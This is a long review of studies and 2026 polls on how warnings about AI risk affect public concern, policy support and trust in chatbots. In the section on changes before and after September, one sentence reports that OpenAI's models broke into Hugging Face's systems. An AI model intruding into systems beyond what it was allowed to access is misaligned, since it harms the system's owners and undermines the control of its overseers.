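Stories about individuals seem to raise concern about AI more than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read a short story about one danger, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some read about a single victim, while others read about the same problem in figures. Concern rose after every story, but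 more after those about a single victim, which readers also found more vivid.

Everyone in this study read a story, so there was no control group to show how much concern would have risen without one. The comparison between the two versions is sound because participants were randomly assigned to them. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one set in the future. A story about a disaster that hasn't happened can therefore hold people's attention if it focuses on one victim. This is much harder to do for human extinction, which has no single victim.

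The researchers don't say whether more concern would be good, and they mention the television series *Chernobyl* as one that may have been too vivid. A story can frighten people about something very unlikely, so a rise in concern does not mean that the audience understands the danger better.

### Studies without a control group

Some researchers have asked people about AI before and after a warning. This costs less than an experiment, but even when opinions change a lot, the researchers can't tell how much of the change the warning caused.

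In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival, published one of the earliest studies of this kind. Its researcher, Alexia Georgiadis, ran ten surveys in the United States and the Netherlands with 50 people in each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and gave a new estimate a few minutes later. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

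Georgiadis also asked people to list and rank possible causes of extinction. She counted their awareness as higher if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. By this measure, awareness rose for 40% of people on average, and for 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. But some people will change their ranking for no particular reason when they have to write it out twice. If 15% would have moved AI up anyway and another 15% would have moved it down, counting only the rises would show a 15% gain from a video with no effect. Each survey also had only 50 people, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points, so the study is a poor guide to which videos and articles worked best.

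The newest before-and-after study took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent about 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results for the 89 people, about half the audience, who answered both surveys.

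Respondents chose from seven ranges to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper's summary reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

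| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most. This is plausible, since people who know an argument well learn little from hearing it again. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when the talk could have changed how much people thought they had known. The fall among experts is based on two people, and the researchers call it tentative.

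The audience was also not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. This left little room for agreement to rise, although the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Some listeners may have reported higher estimates to fit in, even though the survey was anonymous. Of the 129 people who took the first survey, 40 did not complete the second or could not be matched to it, and some of them may have left because they disliked the talk. Soares was also one of the two researchers measuring how persuasive his talk was.

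A randomised study could deal with most of these problems by inviting a hundred people who wanted to attend, letting half of them in, and surveying everyone afterwards, but it wouldn't show how long the change lasts. The Observatory didn't follow up its participants either, although its summary mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. The experiments on extinction warnings described here have no reported follow-ups weeks later. They measure opinion minutes after a warning, before friends, other news or ordinary life could affect it.

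### From belief to action

People who want governments to regulate AI need the public to sign petitions, write to politicians and vote, as well as to believe that AI is more dangerous. Extinction warnings have done badly at getting people to take these actions.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans a series of messages in October 2025 and asked which would do most to get them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Respondents came from online panels, and the team weighted the results by traits including age, education and 2024 vote.

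Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A message's score rises each time someone picks it as the most compelling and falls each time someone picks it as the least. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas many would call every message important on an ordinary rating scale.

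Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method shows only how messages do relative to each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme would come last even if all 18 messages persuaded people to contact their representatives. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. Mental health did poorly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero. Existential risk might also have done better with other wording, though its low rank in so many groups suggests a more general weakness.

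The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as political. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore score highest in the survey without leading people to take political action.

A preregistered British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reports that human extinction scored 14 out of 100 on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

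The petition is the most valuable part of the study because signing it is an action, if a small one. But the post doesn't break down the signatures by group. Readers of the extinction text may have signed less often, or they may have signed just as often despite saying they felt less willing to act. The index scores don't show which happened, and a score of 14 doesn't mean 14% of people were willing to do something.

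Both studies found that extinction was the weakest theme, but they differed on the strongest. Jobs came first in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, which did not test environmental harm, the strongest theme in the British study. The countries also differ, and current events affect people's answers. According to the post, anger about child safety surged in the British answers during a scandal over fake nude images made with Musk's chatbot, Grok.

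The post also compares a London protest in February 2026 by PauseAI, which campaigns about extinction, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest, while the petition got more than 1,800 signatures. This is weak evidence, because joining a march takes far more effort than signing a petition. The Social Change Lab itself was more cautious. Its director wrote in a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in controlled settings may fail to move people in the real world.

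### Why belief and action come apart

These results can all be true, because believing a warning and wanting to act on it are different outcomes. Reading about extinction makes people somewhat more likely to say that AI could cause it, but does less than reading about other subjects to make them want to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The first reason is also hard to reconcile with the Oxford dissertation, in which the most frightening article raised both perceived risk and support for a pause. If people had shut out the message to protect themselves, neither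 should have risen.

The third explanation fits the evidence better. Weapons of mass destruction are also catastrophic, but messages about them did better than messages about existential risk, and the story of a nerve agent victim was the most compelling one in Ward's experiment. People have seen photographs of Hiroshima and news reports of chemical attacks, but they have seen nothing similar of an AI taking control of the world. Extinction warnings may therefore be less effective more because people cannot picture the disaster than because of its size.

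People also need to believe that action would help. In the Oxford dissertation, support for regulation depended partly on whether readers thought it would be effective. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone, and that even the companies building it can't slow down alone, may reasonably wonder what a petition would achieve. It may be easier to see how to oppose a proposed data centre, which has an address, a planning committee and a hearing date.

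Even opinions about policy move less than beliefs do. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, some of whom read that AI uses a great deal of energy. Reading this lowered their rating of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points compared with a control group, on a scale from −100 to 100. Their support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies rose by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length. Warnings about other risks from AI, such as extinction, may also change beliefs more than support for policy.

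The text about energy also made people 10.5 points more negative about AI's effect on humanity in general. This is further evidence against the distraction hypothesis, this time from the other direction, because a warning about one kind of harm worsened people's view of AI as a whole.

Some campaigners now want to start with familiar harms and work up to unfamiliar ones. Engagious recommended this order after running dial tests in the summer of 2026. Its preferred script opens with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moves on to the Hugging Face incident, and then raises future catastrophe. The firm reports that this worked with men and women of both ideologies. But its focus groups had no comparison, so they can't show whether the order mattered or whether any script containing the Hugging Face incident would have worked as well.

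Trippenbach and colleagues, who take existential risk seriously, hope that public pressure over jobs and children will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, a law that makes companies test chatbots before release to protect teenagers would put inspectors in place who could later test for more dangerous abilities. The team accepts that this might not happen, since politicians could set age limits for chatbots and do nothing more.

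### Why people disagreed with the extinction statement

People who reject a warning can also explain why it didn't persuade them. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans, recruited through Prolific, whether they agreed with the extinction statement and why. About 31% (342 people) disagreed. David Moss and Lance Bush sorted their answers by theme, allowing more than one theme per answer.

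| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

People most often objected to the statement's ranking of AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not to the idea that AI is dangerous. Others asked about climate change, which the statement leaves out. Some of these people might well support AI safety rules if they didn't have to call AI as serious as nuclear war. Counting everyone who "disagrees" with the statement therefore overstates opposition to doing something about AI.

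Only about 80 people, or 7% of the whole sample, wrote that AI would not cause extinction. This doesn't measure how many Americans doubt that it would, because a doubter could have written about climate change instead, or agreed with the statement because extinction would be terrible even if it is unlikely.

Very few people dismissed the idea as science fiction, a reaction campaigners often fear. More said that AI was "not yet" a threat, and treated this as reason enough not to worry now. The people who signed the statement would reply that safety research takes years and has to start before the danger arrives. A warning that describes only how bad extinction would be doesn't address this question of timing.

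Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%). Moss and his colleagues found this only after looking for differences between groups, so it needs confirming in a larger sample. The survey was unweighted, and people don't always know why they hold an opinion. Some who simply disliked the statement may have given the first respectable reason they thought of. The answers are also from 2023, when chatbots could do far less, so fewer people may find "not yet" convincing now.

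### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Searches up to early December 2026 found no experiment with published results that gave people the same extinction warning from different speakers. So nobody has shown whether Americans find the warning more believable from Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei or Jacob Coxon, even though much of the argument about these warnings is about the speakers' motives.

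The closest published test, by Brodeur and colleagues, varied both the content of the texts and their stated source. Some participants read that the information came from a scientist and others that it came from a journalist. The source made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, people's preference for refrigerators that use AI. With so many outcomes, a single difference could easily be due to chance.

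But the two sources were fairly similar. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both groups had reason to think the facts came from scientists. Neither source had a financial stake in the answer. An experiment comparing an independent scientist with the head of an AI company could have a very different result.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that made this comparison in China. In April 2026, 635 adults from an online panel each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about an AI risk. The post came from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. The risk was either visible or invisible. Zhang measured how credible people found the post, how much they feared AI, and their trust in AI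 and in science before and after.

Zhang released the data publicly in June without the results. The six sources and two kinds of risk divide the participants into 12 groups of about 53, too few to detect small differences between particular sources. Chinese and American readers may also judge governments and companies differently.

Stating how many experts agree is another way to borrow their credibility. Researchers on climate change have tested this for years, often by telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Under what is known as the gateway belief model, they expect people to raise their estimate of how far scientists agree, then become more convinced themselves, and finally worry more and support action.

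A meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination found that a single message about scientific agreement raised people's estimates of that agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found effects on belief of 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. At 0.10, a randomly chosen person who saw the message would believe the facts more strongly than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The message had no direct effect on support for public action.

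One objection is that participants may just repeat the number they have read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* tests this with the worst-case assumption that everyone who answered at or near 97% was remembering the figure or trying to please the researchers. Even then, the messages corrected some people's misperceptions.

The available experiments on AI concern its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. These effects were indirect. People who thought scientists agreed held more favourable beliefs and felt more hope, both of which were associated with more support. The results also varied with how well people thought scientists could work together.

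A similar message about danger would be harder to convey for AI, because AI researchers don't agree the way climate scientists do. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe in the AI Impacts survey varied very widely, with a median of 5%. Some readers would find that figure terrifying, and others would be relieved that it was so low.

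## How worried the public is, and how much it matters to them

In September 2026 the warnings about AI reached the whole United States at once, and several pollsters asked about them in the following weeks. Most Americans said they were worried and wanted AI to develop more slowly, but most had already been worried before September. Ahead of the 3 November midterm elections, voters ranked other issues well above AI.

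### More negative than positive

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys, all using probability samples. In each, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The table shows four of the five.

| Survey, 2026 | Adults | What people judged | Negative | Both equally | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
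| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | Harm or good in general | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Concern or excitement | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Bad or good for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

In the fifth survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*).

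The share of positive answers depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle option. Among those who took a side, more than 80% were negative in the Gallup and Pew surveys, which offered a middle option, compared with about 60% in the two polls that didn't. A middle option seems to attract a larger share of the people who lean positive than of those who lean negative. The questions also cover different subjects, so the middle option may not explain the whole gap. Still, Pew's 9% does not show that only one American in eleven sees much good in AI.

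People also rate AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In the October poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Strong feelings about its effect on society were mostly negative, with 17% calling it extremely bad and 2% extremely good.

Pew Research Center has the longest series of surveys, which ask whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, when the question described AI in slightly different words, and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between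 50% and 52% since. The jump came in the year when chatbots spread and the first famous warnings appeared, so its timing doesn't show which of these made people more concerned.

### How many people fear for human survival

Four polls have asked about AI and the end of humanity, and their headline figures run from 73% down to 16%.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | How concerned people are about a threat to human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
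| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | How large the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% high |
| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | Which causes of human extinction are most likely (up to three) | 16% chose AI |

These results can all be right. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. Someone who thinks this threat is very unlikely could still be somewhat concerned because the outcome would be so terrible.

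Politico asked 2,064 adults about the size of the risk in an online poll, run by the London firm Public First just after Amodei's essay appeared. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). That headline overstates the result, because the poll measured how likely people thought the disaster was, not how they felt about it. "Moderate" is also vague. An AI researcher who gave the median answer of 5% might call that risk small or, given the stakes, rather large.

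In the October poll, people rated several risks one at a time. Extinction came last, with 33% calling the risk high, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% for greater economic inequality. But a third of Americans is a large share for such an extreme outcome. About as many (34%) saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

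The lowest figure comes from YouGov (2025), which gave 1,128 adult citizens from its opt-in panel a list of possible causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, after nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), and just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis (15%). People could choose only three causes, so someone quite worried about AI might have left it out. The poll is also a year older than the others. Its ranking is consistent with the main objection people gave Rethink Priorities in 2023, that other dangers matter more.

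Limiting people to three answers can reverse the difference between the parties. In the YouGov poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, whereas in October 2026 Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction from it. One reason may be that 56% of Democrats chose climate change as one of their three answers, compared with 12% of Republicans. The six-point difference on AI could also be due to chance, since the poll included only 286 Republicans.

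Question wording also affects people's answers about what AI might do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll on 18 September in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked people later that month which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so autonomously. Many of the 52% may also fear autonomous AI but consider it the lesser danger. AI researchers also put misuse ahead of loss of control when they named their biggest worry.

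The Politico poll is unusual because it also included a question about whether the warnings are sincere. About half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% said such statements are marketing. Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many people seem to distrust them but still think they are sincere about the danger. They may doubt the leaders' judgement, or think that someone who believes his product could kill everyone shouldn't be building it.

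### Before and after September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September and Amodei published his essay on the 12th. Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question about AI's harm and good before and after these warnings, and the answers barely changed. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. The share expecting more good was 34% both times. The two-point drop is smaller than the March poll's margin of sampling error, which was 2.6 points even before allowing for weighting.

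The warnings may still have had an effect, because the question was about daily life. Someone could agree with Amodei's essay and still expect AI to help with tasks like filing taxes. Repeating a question about human survival in the same words over time would be a better test.

Questions about the speed of AI development are closer to what Amodei was asking for. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports similar results from its October poll with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago: 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

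The apparent lack of change is hard to interpret because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. If we leave out Pew's unsure respondents, 75% of the rest said "too quickly" in February. An opt-in survey in May, which YouGov (2026) cites, had put the figure at 71%. Comparisons between pollsters are of little use here, because the share of worried Americans rose slightly or fell by as much as 11 points depending on which earlier poll we choose.

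Pew's own October survey is better evidence, because Pew has put many of the same questions to the same panel for years. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. In *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, published on 9 December, Park (2026) reports that more Americans now worry that AI is moving too fast. According to the accompanying *Methodology* (2026), 88% of the panel members Pew contacted took part, but the response rate is only 3% when everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out is counted.

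The October survey also found sharp rises in the shares of Americans who expect AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years. Young adults drove both rises. Americans were especially wary of AI's effects on the news and human relationships, according to *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (Bonk, 2026). The September warnings did not address any of these subjects. They may have made people gloomier about AI in general, as the text about energy use did in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, but disputes over data centres and AI in schools are a simpler explanation for the two rises.

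Opinion of AI was also getting worse before September. In 2023, Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. The share fell to 31% by 2025 but was back at 39% in May 2026, four months before Coxon resigned. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36% to 47% in a year. A further rise in 2027 could be an effect of the warnings or a continuation of the existing trend.

Neither comparison can separate the effect of the warnings from that of everything else that happened in 2026, because there was no control group that heard nothing from Coxon or Amodei. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in May 2026. By October, about two thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country, and even more opposed having one nearby.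 President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" during an election campaign, which may have reassured some of his supporters and alarmed some of his opponents.

When a big event happens during a survey, some researchers compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. This is closer to an experiment because there is less time for anything else to change. A poll running from 5 to 15 September would have been ideal for this, provided the early and late respondents were otherwise similar.

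A real effect could also be too small for ordinary polls to detect. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction had an effect equivalent to one person in four moving up one point on a five-point scale. Suppose the September warnings had the same effect on the half of the population that was paying attention, so that one adult in eight moved up a point. If a third of them went from "not concerned" to "concerned", the share of adults who are concerned would rise by about 4 percentage points. That is roughly the margin of error for comparing two polls of 1,400 people each.

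### Slowing, stopping and safety standards

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, but support for stopping depends on what other options a poll offers. Quinnipiac gave people four options in September. About 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In a Politico poll two weeks earlier that offered a simpler choice, 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the possible benefits.

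Some people who choose a pause over carrying on would probably prefer a slowdown if offered one. Politico's 48% therefore overstates how many Americans want a pause as their first choice, and Quinnipiac's 30% understates how many would accept one. The CBS News poll also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. That position is close to what Amodei calls pacing and well short of the prohibition in the 2025 superintelligence statement.

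Safety rules are even more popular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The result is more convincing because the question included a drawback. But slower development isn't much of a drawback to people who already think AI is moving too fast. A question that included higher prices, or China taking the lead, would be a harder test.

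In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly less than half said the same of competing with China. This suggests that competition with China would not change many minds about keeping AI under human control, though respondents did not have to choose between the two goals. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

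These questions are about principles rather than real laws. Nearly everyone can support "independent safety standards" while imagining different inspectors, tests and penalties. Support usually falls once a bill has a price and opponents campaign against it.

### Parties and age groups

Majorities or near-majorities in both parties are worried about AI, but Democrats are now more worried than Republicans. The table shows results from five polls taken in 2026.

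| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June) | 71% | 66% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June) | 56% | 49% |
| Development should pause (Politico, September) | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, October) | about 75% | about 50% |
| AI is bad for society (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October) | 63% | 47% |
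| High risk of human extinction (same poll) | 40% | 24% |

The gap looks wider in the autumn polls than in those from early summer. Republicans may be following Trump, who opposes a slowdown and says it would help China. Dror Walter's remark that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet", may be out of date. But different pollsters asked the two questions about speed, and YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so differences in method may explain some of the apparent change.

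Neither party has persuaded the public that it can manage AI. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted to do a better job on 13 issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats and 19% the Republicans, while 49% trusted neither, the highest share for any issue. In a New York Times/Siena poll of voters a month earlier, Republicans had a small lead on AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Such small leads mean little when so many people favor neither party.

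Young adults are more negative about AI than older ones in most of these polls. In October, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. A survey in February and March by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 53% of people aged 18 to 29 expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. In 2023, however, Gallup found young adults less likely than average to say AI does more harm than good.

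Young people have practical reasons to worry. They have most of their working lives ahead of them, and the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. YouGov's early-summer poll is a partial exception to the pattern, as 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right speed, compared with 18% of older adults.

### Where AI ranked in the midterms

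Concern about AI was widespread, but when several pollsters asked voters which issues mattered most in the midterms, none reported AI among the leading ones.

The most direct comparison of AI with other issues comes from an AP-NORC survey, which put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In another AP-NORC poll, voters of both parties wanted the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran (Associated Press, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026). The economy was the top issue for voters of both parties in a Pew survey reported on 8 October (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). Gallup found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran mattered most to voters (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

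AI can have been the main concern of only a small part of the electorate on election day, eight weeks after Coxon's resignation, though these reports don't give its exact rank. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten voters for every other issue combined, including healthcare, immigration and the war.

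AI did matter in some races as a local issue. The Associated Press reported that data centres had become prominent in major contests, and EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% of people opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Voters who are angry about a data centre may be thinking of electricity bills, water or noise rather than extinction. Voters who fear losing work to AI may tell a pollster that their main issue is the economy. Issue rankings may therefore understate how much AI affects votes. They are a better guide to how much the September warnings mattered to voters, since a fear of human extinction would not be counted under any other issue on the usual lists.

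Hardly anyone chooses a candidate based on AI safety standards, so politicians have a good deal of freedom on the issue. A member of Congress who votes against such standards disagrees with 86% of the public, but may lose few votes.

### Other countries

Americans are among the more pessimistic people in the world about AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that 35% of Americans thought AI's current effect on society was negative, 10% thought it was positive, and most thought it was mixed. In the firm's 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

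These differences are large. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of data about AI, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia said in 2024 that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. The Index took these figures from an earlier Ipsos survey, so the two sources aren't independent. Ipsos surveys people online, and in countries such as China and Indonesia its respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller.

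Between 2022 and 2024, the share of Americans who told Ipsos they saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 4 points, but the share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 13 points. People may have found AI products more useful while becoming more worried about where the technology was going.

Gallup calls a similar pattern between countries the "Paradox of the Worried West". Wealthy countries where many people use AI every day tend to be more fearful about the future, according to Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. But within the United States, Annenberg's survey of February and March found that heavy users were less likely than non-users to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country (34% versus 46%). This may be partly because people who dislike AI avoid it. Something other than AI use could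 explain the paradox, since wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways, including how much people expect their lives to improve and how much they trust their governments.

A Pew survey of 37 countries found a mix of concern and excitement about AI in general, but pessimism about its effects on jobs and economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Both are also among the leading worries in the United States, where far more people see a high risk of job losses than of extinction.

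## Trust in chatbots

Many Americans who distrust AI have used it anyway. In a February poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it (YouGov, 2026). The two shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% of Americans, or a third of those who had used AI, were in both groups.

This is less contradictory than it sounds. Only 23% used AI regularly, so many of the others may have tried a chatbot a few times and been unimpressed. People also use tools they don't trust when a mistake would do little harm. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for a birthday poem but not for medical advice about a lump. The question was also about "AI" in general, so some respondents may have been thinking about AI companies or the future instead of the answers chatbots give them.

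### What people trust chatbots to do

Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens how much they trusted AI to do four things.

| Task | A great deal or a fair amount | Not much or not at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide accurate information | 47% | 45% | 8% |
| Create original ideas | 38% | 52% | 11% |
| Make unbiased decisions | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| Make ethical decisions | 23% | 64% | 13% |

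In one survey, twice as many people trusted AI to give accurate information as trusted it to make ethical decisions. About 47% thought AI was better than professionals at translating languages, but only 10% thought it was better at judging court cases. One possible reason is that people can check a fact or a translation against a reference, but not the fairness of a court's sentence.

The apparent level of trust also depends on the answer options. In November 2025, half of the adults surveyed for NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) had at least some trust in information from AI, but only 5% had a lot. A month later, researchers at the University of South Carolina found that 34% had high or very high confidence in AI tools. "Some trust" is a much easier standard to meet than "high confidence", so these results don't conflict.

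The South Carolina researchers surveyed 1,051 adults and found about as much confidence in AI tools as in news organisations, though confidence in most institutions was low. Among people who used AI in their writing and other communication, searching for news and information was one of the most common tasks. Yet nearly half of all respondents said they would not trust articles written entirely by AI. A chatbot's news summary is also written by AI, but people may see it as a search result rather than journalism.

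British adults seem more trusting. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 people in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Between 63% and 70% trusted the accuracy of chatbots at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, compared with 38% on personal relationships. On most topics, people trusted chatbots less than experts, search engines, and friends and family, but more than newspapers, television and social media.

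The sample probably exaggerates British trust in chatbots. Enock and Margetts recruited it through Prolific, the paid survey website, and 93% of the participants had used a chatbot. An Ipsos study for the BBC in 2026 found that 58% of the British public had used one.

### Knowing that chatbots make mistakes

Chatbots sometimes state false information as confidently as true information, an error known as a hallucination. Most Americans know that this happens. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 53% said they had seen a wrong answer that sounded real. About two thirds rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Only 47% had heard anyone say that AI can "hallucinate".

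Some misunderstandings remain. Only 18% thought that a well-written prompt always gets a true answer from an AI, but another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed.

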